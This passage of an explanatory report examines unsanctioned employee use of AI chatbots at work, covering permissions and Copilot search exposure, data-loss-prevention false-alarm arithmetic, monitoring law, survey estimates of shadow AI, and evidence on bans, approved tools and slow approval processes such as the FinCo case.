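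Permissions are the only control that limits the harm in all four cases. The marketer could paste 2,000 customers into a chatbot only because the customer database allowed the export. If marketers could export only customers' regions and renewal dates, the list would be less useful to a thief, perhaps without hurting the campaign. Bello and Hastings make the same point about personal accounts, which access management can't control directly. Tighter permissions reduce the amount of valuable information people can copy into those accounts.

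### When the assistant can search everything

An ordinary chatbot works with what the user pastes in, while Microsoft 365 Copilot also searches the user's emails, documents and meetings. Vestland fylkeskommune (2025), a Norwegian county government, explains in a project report that Copilot has the same access to data as the person using it. Copilot therefore gives nobody new permissions, but many employees already have permission to open far more than they know about.

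Suppose a manager at the insurer saved a list of planned redundancies three years ago in a folder that the whole company can open. Nobody else knows it is there. Then an employee asks the assistant whether their department is going to change, and the search brings up the list. The folder's permissions were always wrong, but before the company had the assistant, an employee could only have found the list by chance.

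An assistant can also combine details that reveal little separately, such as a customer's address in one file, an illness in another and a missed payment in a third. DataEthics.eu warns public bodies that anything they let Copilot access can be used and combined in completely new ways.

A company might try to solve this by giving the model rules about who may know what. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) tested several models with synthetic company data, and none followed the access rules consistently, even with simpler data and rules. Grok-2, one of the better models, is now several generations old, so current models may do better. It is still safer to apply permissions before the search, because a model can't reveal a file it never receives.

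Before it turns the assistant on, the insurer should therefore look for folders that are open to everyone and withdraw access from people who have changed jobs. It can then use the audit log to find sensitive files that the assistant opened for the wrong people. This is slow work, and excessive restrictions would make the assistant useless. Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, says each organisation must itself assess the privacy consequences of Copilot, based on its data and the tasks it has in mind.

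### False alarms

Data loss prevention (DLP) software can easily detect the customer list, because simple pattern matching will find its 2,000 policy numbers, which all have the same format. A question about "the family whose bakery burned down in March" may identify a customer just as surely, but it contains no pattern to match.

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested pattern matching on synthetic prompts. On prompts with personal data, it caught 67% of the sensitive ones and raised no false alarms. On a set covering healthcare, finance and company secrets, it caught 68% but also flagged half of the safe prompts. The published rates imply that this second set had only 50 prompts, so its results are rough. The researchers' own, more elaborate system also caught 68% on this set but flagged 79% of the safe prompts. The paper also claims 92% precision and under 12% false positives,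 but its results table doesn't support those figures.

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms if sensitive prompts are rare. At a hypothetical company, employees send 100,000 prompts a day, of which 0.5% are sensitive. A detector that catches 90% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce 450 correct alerts and 1,990 false alarms a day.

| | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Total |
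|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| No alert | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 alerts, or about 18%, are correct. The detector classifies 98% of harmless prompts correctly, but there are 199 harmless prompts for every sensitive one, so the 2% it wrongly flags account for most of the alerts.

If the company blocks every flagged prompt, it stops 450 disclosures a day and interrupts legitimate work 1,990 times. Having staff review all 2,440 alerts at five minutes each would take about 203 hours a day, which is full-time work for 25 people.

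A warning takes up much less of employees' time than a block. Someone who knows their prompt is harmless can dismiss the warning in perhaps ten seconds, so all 1,990 false alarms would take about five and a half hours across the company. But people whose prompts are sensitive can dismiss it too. If a third of them do, 150 sensitive prompts get through on top of the 50 that the detector misses either way. People who see four wrong warnings for every right one may also stop reading them.

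The company can raise the share of correct alerts by focusing on teams that send sensitive prompts more often. In a claims team where 5% of prompts are sensitive, the same detector would produce 450 correct alerts and 190 false ones from 10,000 prompts, so 70% of alerts would be correct. The company can also write narrower rules. If these cut the false alarm rate across the whole company from 2% to 0.2% and detection stayed at 90%, 69% of alerts would be correct, though narrower rules would probably miss more sensitive prompts.

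It makes sense to block prompts when false alarms are rare and a leak would be serious, such as when a prompt contains hundreds of policy numbers, and to warn users about vaguer matches. Desai and colleagues' system takes a similar approach, blocking high-risk prompts, asking the user to confirm medium-risk ones and replacing low-risk details with placeholders.

Some products don't offer a warning that the user can override. Edge's rules for outside AI services only allow or block, as does Anthropic's hook, although its refusal can include an explanation of what was wrong. Anthropic also offers a "shadow mode", which records what the insurer's server would have blocked without blocking anything. The insurer could use it to count false alarms before it starts blocking.

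### The cost to employees

Software that can find a customer list in a prompt can also find anything else employees type into the company chatbot, which might include a question about a medical symptom or a draft complaint about their manager. OpenAI lets users lock a chat with a PIN. An employee could easily think this hides the chat from their employer, but the text still appears in logs that the employer can retrieve.

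Even records without any text, such as login times, internet addresses and lists of opened files, can show when someone works, roughly where, and on what. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this about their own software, which checks company laptops for AI agents every hour. It doesn't read prompts or documents, but its findings form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Logs can also create a security risk, since a DLP system that saves every blocked prompt also stores the sensitive data in it, such as a customer list.

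NTNU limits who may use chat logs and why. Only operations and security staff in the IT department can open the logs, after activating their access in three steps, and the system permanently records this. They may open them for security incidents, problems that users report, legal obligations, and users' requests for their own data. The university rules out using the logs to monitor individuals, make decisions about them or investigate cheating. It tells users about any access, before or afterwards. These limits are the university's own promises about data it holds, but the permanent record of access makes a breach easier to prove.

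The law also limits monitoring. Canale and Soulis describe the European and French rules, which they consider among the strictest. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring. For a private company, this is typically its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Public authorities can't use that basis for their official tasks, so they need another. Consent is rarely valid, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. The employer must also collect no more data than it needs, tell employees what it collects, and assess in advance how monitoring would affect them if it is likely to pose a high risk to their rights.

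French law goes further, barring employers from collecting personal information about an employee through a device they have not told the employee about beforehand. Companies with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council before introducing monitoring. France's data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work. A multinational may therefore need different settings for the same software in different countries.

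Some monitoring products work without the user noticing. Microsoft's guidance on discovering AI apps rates the effect on users as low, because they notice nothing unless the company blocks something. Silent monitoring avoids interruptions and doesn't alert an employee who is stealing data, but it also doesn't teach the rules to an employee who doesn't know them.

Canale and Soulis designed their software to inform users instead. When it finds an AI agent, it shows the employee a notice with the company's policy and the approved alternatives. The employee has to acknowledge the notice, and the software records which version of the text they saw, so the company can show that it informed them. The acknowledgement doesn't count as consent to monitoring, and the company must still tell the whole workforce about the software beforehand.

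In the version Canale and Soulis tested, the notice reappears at every scan while the agent remains, even if the company has approved the agent. They expect this to annoy people and suggest showing notices about approved tools less often. They also recommend running the software without notices at first, so the company can measure false alarms and complete its list of approved tools before interrupting anyone. In France, the company would still have to inform employees and consult the works council before that silent phase.

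## How much AI use takes place outside IT's control, and why?

Probably between a fifth and a third of employees at large companies use AI for work without their IT department's approval or oversight. Nobody can count them exactly, because company logs don't cover personal phones and people who break a rule have reason to keep quiet about it. Researchers either collect data from software on work devices or survey employees and managers. These methods measure different things, which helps explain why published figures range from about 20% to more than 70%.

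### Accounts on work devices

Verizon, an American telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes an annual study of security incidents based on data from almost a hundred contributors. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reached AI services on those devices through non-corporate accounts, slightly fewer than the year before. The incidents in this edition date from November 2024 to October 2025, so the picture is already more than a year old.

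Neither percentage measures shadow AI across the workforce. The 45% includes people who use an approved tool exactly as IT intended, and the 67% leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI. But if the 67% is a share of the same regular users, multiplying the two gives an estimate:

0.45 × 0.67 ≈ 0.30

In a company of 1,000 people, 450 would use AI regularly on a work device, and about 300 of them would do so through an account the company doesn't control.

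Verizon's summary doesn't make clear whether the two figures refer to the same group of users. The previous edition supports the calculation. According to the security company DomainTools, that edition found that 14% of employees routinely used generative AI on work devices, and that 72% of this group did so with non-corporate email addresses. But CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* (2026), a blog post, describes the 67% as a share of everyone who accesses AI on a work device, which would include occasional users. In that case, 30% is a minimum. For example, if 60% of employees used AI at least occasionally, about 40% of all employees would be using non-corporate accounts.

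The calculation is valid only if both percentages come from the same group of companies. CyberSensus attributes both to Keep Aware, a browser security vendor, which makes a mismatch less likely. But the estimate may therefore describe Keep Aware's customers better than companies in general.

The same multiplication for the previous edition gives about 10% of employees, so the estimate tripled in a year even though the share of users on non-corporate accounts fell slightly. Unless a change in the companies that supplied the data explains the increase, most of it came from more people having started to use AI.

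Account type is an imperfect guide to shadow AI. The 67% may include an employee who asks a personal chatbot for a recipe on a work laptop, but it misses one who photographs a contract with a personal phone and uploads it from that phone. People can also register for a free chatbot with their work email address. In the previous edition, 17% of the regular users had corporate addresses but did not log in through the company's authentication system.

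Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* counts conversations instead of people, using data from LayerX, a browser security vendor that Akamai recently bought. About 47% of AI conversations at LayerX's customers went through personal identities. Of the rest, 14% used a work email address with a personal subscription, so about 55% of all conversations took place outside a business plan.

A share of conversations can't be converted directly into a share of employees, because a few people account for much of the use. If nine employees each hold two conversations through personal accounts, and a tenth holds 40 through the company's account, 90% of the employees use personal accounts but only 31% of the conversations take place through them. Use is similarly uneven in Akamai's data, where the average user had 36 conversations and the most active 5% had at least 144 each.

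### What employees report

Lenovo, which sells computers and services for managing them, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 staff. According to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, between one-fifth and one-third were using AI outside IT's oversight and governance. Verizon's 30% figure falls within this range.

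The agreement is encouraging, but Lenovo's range is hard to interpret because a single survey question normally produces one percentage. The ends of the range are close to two other results: 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools, and 31% said it provided no training. If Lenovo built its range from answers like these, the range partly measures what employers fail to provide, and an employee without training may still be using an approved tool. Lenovo's respondents also use AI unusually often. Only 1% never used it for work, whereas 47% of employed Americans in Gallup's August survey used it less than a few times a year or not at all.

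The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the largest study, reports a higher figure, finding that 44% of employees who use AI had done so in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The workplace results come from the roughly 32,000 workers among them. KPMG's member firms sell advice on AI, although university researchers led the study.

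The 44% is a share of AI users, so it leaves out the 27% of employees who never use AI at work. It also includes people who broke a rule only "rarely". Among all employees, about 32% have broken a rule at least once, and about 23% have done so sometimes or more often. These figures are much closer to the other estimates than 44% is.

The question also covers conduct that isn't shadow AI, such as putting forbidden data into an approved tool. Conversely, employees can't break a policy their organisation doesn't have, and in the same study 41% said theirs had no policy or guidance on generative AI. Another 19% didn't know. Behaviour that typically breaks rules, such as uploading company information to public tools, was most common where employees reported a ban (67%) and least common where they reported no policy (33%). Part of this gap may arise because any use breaks a ban.

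| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Employees who regularly use AI on work devices, approved or not | 45% |
| Verizon | AI users on work devices who use non-corporate accounts | 67% |
| Akamai | AI conversations through personal identities | 47% |
| Lenovo, in HCAMag | Employees who use AI outside IT's oversight | 20% to 33% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | AI-using employees who have ever broken an AI policy | 44% |

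### Why some surveys report far more

In a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing digital operations, 66% of office workers had used AI tools that their company did not allow, according to Lee, a reporter at DigitalToday. Microsoft gives a similar figure, 71%, for UK employees.

Questions about whether someone has ever used AI outside IT's control produce higher numbers than questions about regular use, because a person who tried a free chatbot once in 2024 gives the same answer as a person who uses one every morning. The results also depend on who is surveyed. Office workers use AI more than drivers or nurses do, and a survey limited to AI users leaves out the people most likely to say no.

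The definition of "unapproved" can have an even larger effect. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of employees who use AI said they used free public tools and 42% said they used tools from their employer; respondents could choose both. Counting every free tool as shadow AI would give a figure of 70%, but some employers permit free tools and others have never decided whether to.

Many sponsors sell a remedy for unapproved AI use. Microsoft sells Copilot as an alternative to consumer chatbots, and security companies sell software that detects unapproved tools. This gives them a reason to choose broad questions and publicise the largest result, though it doesn't make their data false. Errors in retelling usually inflate the numbers further. LayerX describes Verizon's 45% as employees using unauthorised tools, although Verizon explicitly included authorised use. The photo caption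 on Lee's article says that 72% of office workers secretly use banned AI, but that figure covers only companies with at least 1,500 employees.

### Inside 27 Australian infrastructure operators

Percentages reveal little about what people do with these tools. The best source for that is the Australian study by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, who interviewed 32 people at 27 operators (ten in energy, ten in water and seven in communications) between December 2025 and April 2026. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered what participants knew or suspected about unapproved AI, which risks they saw and how their organisation responded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no security product to promote, funded the study.

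Participants at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common, and one manager guessed that 80% or 90% of people used it. The remaining organisation reported none, which its interviewee attributed to blocking unapproved tools early. Because the count is of organisations, it's possible that only a minority of employees use unapproved tools at many of the 26.

Employees mostly used public chatbots to draft reports and emails, summarise documents and look up regulations. One participant described a ten-page research report written with Google's Gemini. Some developers used Claude for code, and a few employees built their own systems for searching company documents, which IT discovered only when the employees wanted to share them. Participants knew of no unapproved AI agents. System administrators, whose accounts can change settings for everyone else, also used unapproved tools, and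 one interviewee admitted using one to prepare a technical report.

The material employees shared included engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys. One organisation's logs showed a large volume of documents going into ChatGPT. At another, staff breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. A third organisation's data loss prevention software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, though some were probably false alarms.

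Participants reported no catastrophic harm, and several called the incidents minor. One considered a leak less important because it contained no customer data. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues object that this standard suits a shop better than a power company, whose internal documents could help an attacker even if they name no customers. The lack of known harm is weak evidence of safety. If an attacker used a drawing that an employee had uploaded from a personal phone, the operator might never trace the attack to the upload.

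Most organisations combined several controls. They monitored AI use more often than they blocked it, partly to learn which tools employees wanted. Some showed a warning screen before a chatbot opened, and some granted exceptions if a manager formally accepted the risk. Many supplied an approved tool, and a few restricted public tools only after supplying one. Nearly all relied on training or awareness campaigns. The training covered sensitive data but rarely shadow AI.

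Many participants doubted that blocking could work. Employees can switch to a phone or photograph their screen, and a company that pushes them onto personal devices loses the chance to see what they are doing and talk to them about it. Others worried that blocking would damage trust or discourage useful experiments. These doubts came mostly from people whose organisations had chosen not to block everything. The one organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked everything. Its block may have succeeded, or its employees may have moved to phones that IT couldn't monitor, and there is no way to tell which from an interview with a manager.

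Eighteen of the study's 32 participants were executives or senior managers, and only one had a role in security and risk. Senior staff know about policies, budgets and reported incidents, but they usually learn what a field engineer does with a chatbot only if monitoring detects it or the engineer mentions it. They may also play down incidents that reflect badly on a regulated company. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and acknowledge that they may have missed some frontline practices. The study is therefore better evidence of how organisations respond to shadow AI than of how many employees use it.

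### Why employees go around IT

Participants in the Australian study named productivity as a main reason. A chatbot can shorten a report or prepare someone for a meeting within minutes, while any harm is uncertain and may come much later. Deadlines make using one more tempting. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a correlation of 0.31 between strain at work and what they call complacent use of AI, such as relying on output without checking it. The correlation is modest, since strain would account for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use (0.31² ≈ 0.10), and it doesn't establish which causes the other. Nearly half of employees also worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI.

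Some employees have no approved tool, or have one that doesn't do what they need. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes Lenovo's account of a workforce in which some employees get tools and training from IT while others manage alone with consumer services. At the Australian operators, some company databases dated from the 1980s, and outside chatbots seemed better at pulling scattered information together. Unapproved use continued after Copilot arrived, particularly where people found Copilot less capable or harder to get. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% of respondents had used AI tools to get around limits in approved software.

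Even a good official tool doesn't help an employee who needs it before it is approved. One Australian participant worked with five-year planning cycles, and another warned that a four-year regulatory cycle could leave no money for a technology nobody had anticipated. An employee can open a free account in minutes, so using an unapproved tool may have become a habit by the time the company approves one. One interviewee said that people were already using ChatGPT when the policies arrived and had carried on.

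Many employees don't know the rules. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's study, 56% of those who used AI had done so at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Vague approvals add to the confusion. An employee who is allowed to open a spreadsheet and to use Copilot could reasonably assume that they are allowed to use Copilot on the spreadsheet.

Executives can weaken a clear rule by encouraging people to ignore it. If the chief executive tells everyone to try AI while the policy requires a six-month review, many employees will start without waiting for the review. Several Australian participants described leaders whose enthusiasm for AI amounted to permission to experiment, even where formal rules lagged behind. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed their company held executives to different standards.

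No study separates these causes well enough to rank them. The Australian account is also largely based on managers' explanations of other people's behaviour, though employees' own answers support much of it, including the lack of tools and the uncertainty about rules. Those answers also suggest that rules deter some people. Of the employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. They make up about 4% of all employees, far fewer than the 32% who had broken a rule.

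### Workaround or misconduct?

Unapproved AI use often makes sense for the employee, who saves an hour while the company and its customers bear most of the risk. For the same reason, it may be a bad decision overall. An insurance marketer who pastes 2,000 customers' details into a personal chatbot finishes the campaign sooner, but the customers never agreed to the risk.

Participants in the Australian study saw little malice, describing employees who didn't recognise information as sensitive or didn't know which tools the company had approved. Kiteworks' *Employees Exporting Internal Data via Shadow AI* makes a similar argument from Verizon's data on insiders who misused their access. Convenience was the motive in 60% of those breaches, and Kiteworks, a security vendor, attributes this to friction at work. But Verizon still classified the breaches as misuse, and an employee with an understandable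 reason can still knowingly break a rule and cause one.

Concealment is the best evidence for misconduct, and it is common. More than half of AI-using employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's study had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own. In PagerDuty's survey, a third of those who used AI for work said they would deliberately keep it from a manager, and some used personal devices to avoid leaving traces. But people hide AI use for reasons that have little to do with security. Some feared their colleagues' reactions, and 29% said unclear rules made them reluctant to disclose it. An employee may also hide their use of an approved tool to get credit for the work.

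Drafting a routine email with a free chatbot is better described as a workaround than as misconduct when the rules are vague and the company offers nothing better. The word "misconduct" fits when someone knows the rule, has a suitable approved tool and sends customer data to a personal account anyway. The surveys don't cover all of these circumstances together, so they can't show how many cases fall into each group. The harmless cases may well be the majority, but the serious ones are not rare. More than a third of PagerDuty's respondents had put customer information into public AI systems.

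Employers differ in how they treat people they catch using AI without approval. Several Australian operators used incidents as training opportunities. In PagerDuty's survey, more than half of discovered violations led to informal guidance, and 48% led to formal discipline.

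## Do bans, approved alternatives and faster approvals reduce unsanctioned use?

Employees under a ban are much less likely to use AI, though some keep using it in secret. There is less evidence that approved tools or faster approvals reduce unsanctioned use. Researchers have mostly measured whether people use AI at work, and have rarely checked whether they use the product and account their employer approved.

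Surveys from Denmark suggest that far fewer people use AI under a ban than without one, which is evidence against critics' frequent claim that bans only drive AI use underground. The claim is more accurate about the people who continue, some of whom make an effort to avoid getting caught.

### Predictions and behaviour

In a 2025 survey by EisnerAmper, an American accounting and consulting firm, 28% of respondents said they would use AI at work even if their employer banned it. Answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to behaviour. People who have never faced a ban risk nothing by saying they would ignore it and may comply once a colleague gets a warning, while others who sincerely intend to comply may use AI anyway when a report is due in an hour.

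Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Chat First, Worry Later* that employees who lose access to ChatGPT will probably switch to tools that nobody has vetted. Their survey can't test this because all 224 participants already used ChatGPT for work, which left out anyone whom a ban had stopped. Participants answered around the start of 2024, and the policies they could choose from included various restrictions but no total ban.

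The survey offers more evidence on milder rules. The 103 participants whose organisations had a policy on generative AI used ChatGPT for a somewhat wider range of tasks than the others did. It made little difference whether the policy limited who could use the tool or how they could use it. Clear limits may have made people more confident, or companies may write policies once their staff already use AI for many things. Even participants with a policy were not well informed about how ChatGPT handles data, and correctly judged fewer than 40% of statements about it.

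*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) provides the best evidence on what people do under a ban. In late 2024, the two economists surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as software development, marketing, law, office work and teaching. The economists linked the answers to official records of each person's job, pay and experience to compare similar people in the same occupation whose employers had different rules.

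About 43% of these workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them, and 6%, or roughly 1,500 people, said it prohibited them. The rest reported no policy or didn't know. Under a ban, the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot for work was about a third of the baseline rate.

Humlum and Vestergaard give this fraction but not the rate itself, which can be estimated from the overall figures. Of the whole sample, 60% had used a chatbot for work. If the baseline is everyone without a ban, then about 62% of that group and about 21% of people under a ban had done so (0.94 × 62% + 0.06 × 21% ≈ 60%). For the true rate to be the same in both groups, two-thirds of the users under a ban would have had to hide their use from the researchers as well as from their employer.

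Men were more likely than women to keep using AI under a ban. About 80% of the usual gender gap remained, even though overall use was much lower. On the estimate above, roughly a quarter of men and a sixth of women would keep using it. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a similar result from a Norwegian experiment, in which Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson presented bachelor's students with hypothetical situations. The gap in that experiment arose largely because male students would keep using ChatGPT after a ban. A company that bans AI without enforcing the ban may therefore give an advantage to the people most willing to ignore it.

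### Did the bans cause the difference?

Employers chose their own policies, so the Danish comparison can't prove that bans caused the lower use. The remaining bans were in some of the occupations that handle sensitive data or need high factual accuracy, such as financial advice and law. Comparing people within the same occupation removes part of this problem. Within occupations, a firm's size, age, productivity and ownership explained less than 1% of the variation in bans, so the firms with bans were not obviously unusual. But they may still have attracted more cautious staff, or given them work for which a chatbot was little help. In the 2026 version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard call their comparisons of employer policies descriptive.

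Workers also reported their employer's policy themselves, and 18% didn't know it. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day without knowing that their company bans it would probably appear under "don't know", which makes bans look more effective than they are. The question about use makes bans look less effective, because it covers any past use of a chatbot for work. A person who tried one in early 2023 and stopped when the ban arrived still counts as a user.

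In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's survey, employees who reported a ban were the most likely to upload company information to public tools. This does not necessarily contradict the Danish result, because the answers came only from people who use AI at work and so left out everyone whom a ban had persuaded to stop. People who keep using AI despite a ban are disproportionately willing to break rules, so a ban could easily reduce the number of users by two-thirds and still leave a group that behaves worse on average.

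The Danish answers are also two years old. Chatbots have become much more capable since then, so employees now give up more by obeying a ban. A study would be more convincing if it followed the same workers before and after their employer introduced or lifted a ban, and checked their work devices as well as asking them about their use.

### Who bears the cost of a ban

AI can save some employees hours of work. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, mostly in mid-2024 and the rest in early 2025. Many relied on screen readers, which read text aloud but are little help with a flow chart or a screenshot of code. One participant said that checking 1,000 lines of code character by character for an error could take a whole day, and that ChatGPT had found the missing parentheses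 on line 998.

Before they had AI, participants often had to ask a sighted colleague for help or build their own tools, sometimes outside working hours. Asking repeatedly was uncomfortable, and several participants worried about looking less competent. One had lost contracts after clients learned that he was blind. With AI, he could handle visual material without mentioning his disability.

Eight participants worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and five of them admitted using it secretly. Three participants said they used a personal laptop to keep AI off their work devices. One participant, who sometimes had other employees reporting to them, had noticed unauthorised use and ignored it because the work seemed to improve. Eight people are far too few to estimate how often employees break bans, and these employees had unusually strong reasons to do so. But others in the study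 waited for permission, including one who found it hard to resist using AI until the employer changed its policy.

Secret use can also be riskier for this group. A sighted programmer can glance at an answer and compare it with the documentation, while someone using a screen reader has to listen to both. Several participants therefore asked colleagues to check AI output, which under a ban would mean admitting they had used AI.

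An approved tool may not help employees who can't use it. One participant's employer built an internal version of ChatGPT, but it was inaccessible to him. Cha and colleagues recommend that employers allow AI as a flexible accommodation for disabled employees, and that purchasing staff check a product's accessibility before the company adopts it. The insurance company from earlier sections could check this cheaply by including a screen-reader user in its pilot.

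For other employees, how much time a ban would take from them depends on the job. In the Danish survey, marketing professionals who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement reported saving 6.8% of their working hours, or about 2.7 hours in a 40-hour week. Financial advisers in the same position reported saving 2.2%, and teachers 1.0%, or 24 minutes. These are people's own estimates, but they suggest that a ban would frustrate a marketing team far more than a school.

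### A model in which bans fail by assumption

Bello and Hastings are more critical of bans. They built a mathematical model of how companies can govern employees' personal AI accounts, with five levels of maturity. A company at level 1 has only a written ban, and its remaining risk is close to the baseline. This result follows from how they set up the model, so it isn't evidence against bans.

They begin by counting seven families of security software and controls. These include data loss prevention, cloud access security brokers, secure web gateways and identity management. The other three find where sensitive data is stored, check the settings of cloud applications, and manage permissions on cloud systems. The first formula gives the share that a company has switched on:

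Control coverage = active control families ÷ 7

The second formula measures how much of the existing guidance on AI risk a company can't enforce. Bello and Hastings call this the Framework Gap Index. They judge that published frameworks cover most of the relevant risks on paper, but the frameworks were written for AI that the organisation owns. They therefore assume that a company can enforce only a quarter of that coverage when employees use personal accounts:

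Starting gap = 1 − 0.25 × (coverage on paper ÷ total) ≈ 0.77

Security controls then close up to 90% of the gap, in proportion to how many families are active:

Remaining gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × control coverage)

Bello and Hastings report the gaps at levels 1 and 5, and the gap at level 3 follows from their formula.

| Level | What the company has | Active control families | Calculation | Remaining gap |
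|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, prohibition | A written ban | 0 of 7 | 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 0) | 0.77 |
| 3, guardrails | Approved workflows, training and three families of controls | 3 of 7 | 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 3/7) | 0.47 |
| 5, optimised | All seven families, continuous monitoring and a culture of reporting problems | 7 of 7 | 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 1) | 0.08 |

The ban leaves the gap at 0.77 because Bello and Hastings assign it no active controls. Their formula has no term for how many employees obey, so the gap would still be 0.77 even if the ban persuaded every employee to stop using AI.

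Companies can also enforce a ban with software. If a company banned public chatbots and used the three families of controls that level 3 requires, its remaining gap would be 0.47, the same as at a company that offers approved tools and training. The gaps are equal because Bello and Hastings deliberately leave approved tools, training and accountability out of the model's calculation. They argue that putting numbers on these would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

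A final formula combines everything into a governance score from 1 to 5:

Score = 1 + 4 × (0.40*R* + 0.30*C* + 0.30*T*)

Here *R* is the average reduction in three modelled outcomes (the risk of data leaving the company, the time to detect it, and the number of exposed systems), *C* is 1 minus the remaining gap, and *T* is control coverage. The score rises from 1.3 at level 1 to 4.3 at level 5. About two of those three points come from *C* and *T*, which rise automatically as the company switches on more controls, so its score would rise even if the controls did nothing to reduce leaks.

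Bello and Hastings also varied the assumed enforceable share from 15% to 40%, which gave gaps of 0.63 to 0.86 at level 1 and 0.06 to 0.09 at level 5. More controls always gave a better result, but Bello and Hastings acknowledge that the model's structure guarantees this. They present the result as showing the direction of an effect and leave measurement to future work. The model is a reasonable way to set out the argument that a written rule needs technical support, but it provides no evidence about what employees do when their company bans AI.

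### Approved tools

Many companies hope that employees will stop using public chatbots once they have an approved one. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a revised version of their earlier paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) use the same survey from late 2024 to separate three things an employer can do: encourage chatbot use, provide an enterprise chatbot and train staff. The table gives their estimates for a typical worker. The daily figures for a chatbot alone and training alone are their reported differences added to the rate without any initiative.

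| What the employer does | Has ever used a chatbot for work | Uses one daily |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% | 7% |
| Provides an enterprise chatbot only | 57% | About 8% |
| Provides training only | 69% | About 9% |
| Encourages use only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Some employers in the first row allow AI and others have no policy, so the 41% isn't the rate of use under a ban. The table also includes all AI use for work, whether or not the employer approved it.

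Still, it suggests that buying a chatbot isn't enough to change people's habits. Where employers provided an enterprise chatbot without encouragement or training, more people tried AI but hardly any more used it daily. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, who offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly chosen workers. The share who accepted depended heavily on their firm.

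To find out whether an approved tool replaces unapproved ones, researchers would need to know which product and account people use. The Danish survey covered products but did not separate company accounts from personal ones. Among workers whose employer provided a standard enterprise chatbot, 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly and 28% used Copilot. Among those without an enterprise chatbot, 24% used ChatGPT and 10% used Copilot. The higher ChatGPT use among workers with an enterprise chatbot could be entirely approved, because many enterprise chatbots are versions of ChatGPT.

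Encouragement can increase unsanctioned use, because it increases use overall. At the Danish rates, about 210 of 1,000 workers would have used AI at a company that bans it, and about 830 of 1,000 at a company that encourages it. If more than about a quarter of those 830 sometimes use a personal account, the company that encourages AI has more unsanctioned users than the one that bans it. This could easily happen, since about two-thirds of the AI users in Verizon's data used non-corporate accounts.

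That doesn't make the ban the better policy, because employees at the second company can do their most sensitive work in an approved tool, while the 210 at the first have no safe option. The second company also gains whatever time its staff save. But introducing an approved chatbot may not end the use of personal accounts. At the Australian infrastructure operators, unapproved use continued after Copilot arrived. A company also has to provide the chatbot, not just encourage AI use. Among the Danish workers whose employers encouraged AI, 39% had no enterprise version, so many of them presumably used public tools with their employer's consent.

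### How FinCo's reviews sent staff back to unapproved tools

Even a company with a good approved tool can make it too hard to get. The fullest account of this comes from van der Meulen and colleagues at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, who studied a global financial services firm given the pseudonym FinCo.

When generative AI became widely available in late 2022, employees across FinCo's business units began using unapproved tools to draft messages to clients, summarise reports and write marketing copy. Executives were alarmed because a data breach or regulatory violation could threaten the whole firm. Corporate data, IT and ethics staff wrote principles for responsible AI, which included privacy by design and a rule against automated decision-making. The board then asked for a comprehensive policy. Hundreds of people worked on the policy for close to a year, and it was out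 of date by the time they finished.

FinCo also set up AI review committees. Regional committees met monthly to consider low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to consider high-risk ones. Outside these meetings, the risk, compliance, legal, purchasing and architecture teams each applied their own criteria without coordination. On the committees, members who focused on risk consistently outnumbered those who argued for new uses.

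FinCo had built a chatbot called FinGPT so that staff could experiment safely. It blocked outgoing internet traffic, masked personal information and logged conversations. Despite these safeguards, employees needed approval from both the legal team and a review committee before they could use it.

A year later, innovation had almost stopped. One low-risk prototype of an AI agent, which used no sensitive data, took six months to get approval. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors began pitching directly to business leaders who couldn't get projects through the official process. Unsanctioned use became more widespread than it had been before FinCo introduced its controls, and the board ordered an urgent redesign.

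The FinCo case doesn't establish that slow approval caused the increase. AI use was growing at most companies in those years, so it might have spread at FinCo under a fast process too. The published account gives no figures for unsanctioned use before or after, and no results from the redesign. The sequence it describes, in which people tried the official route and then gave up on it, is still plausible.

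### How a small shortfall becomes a long wait

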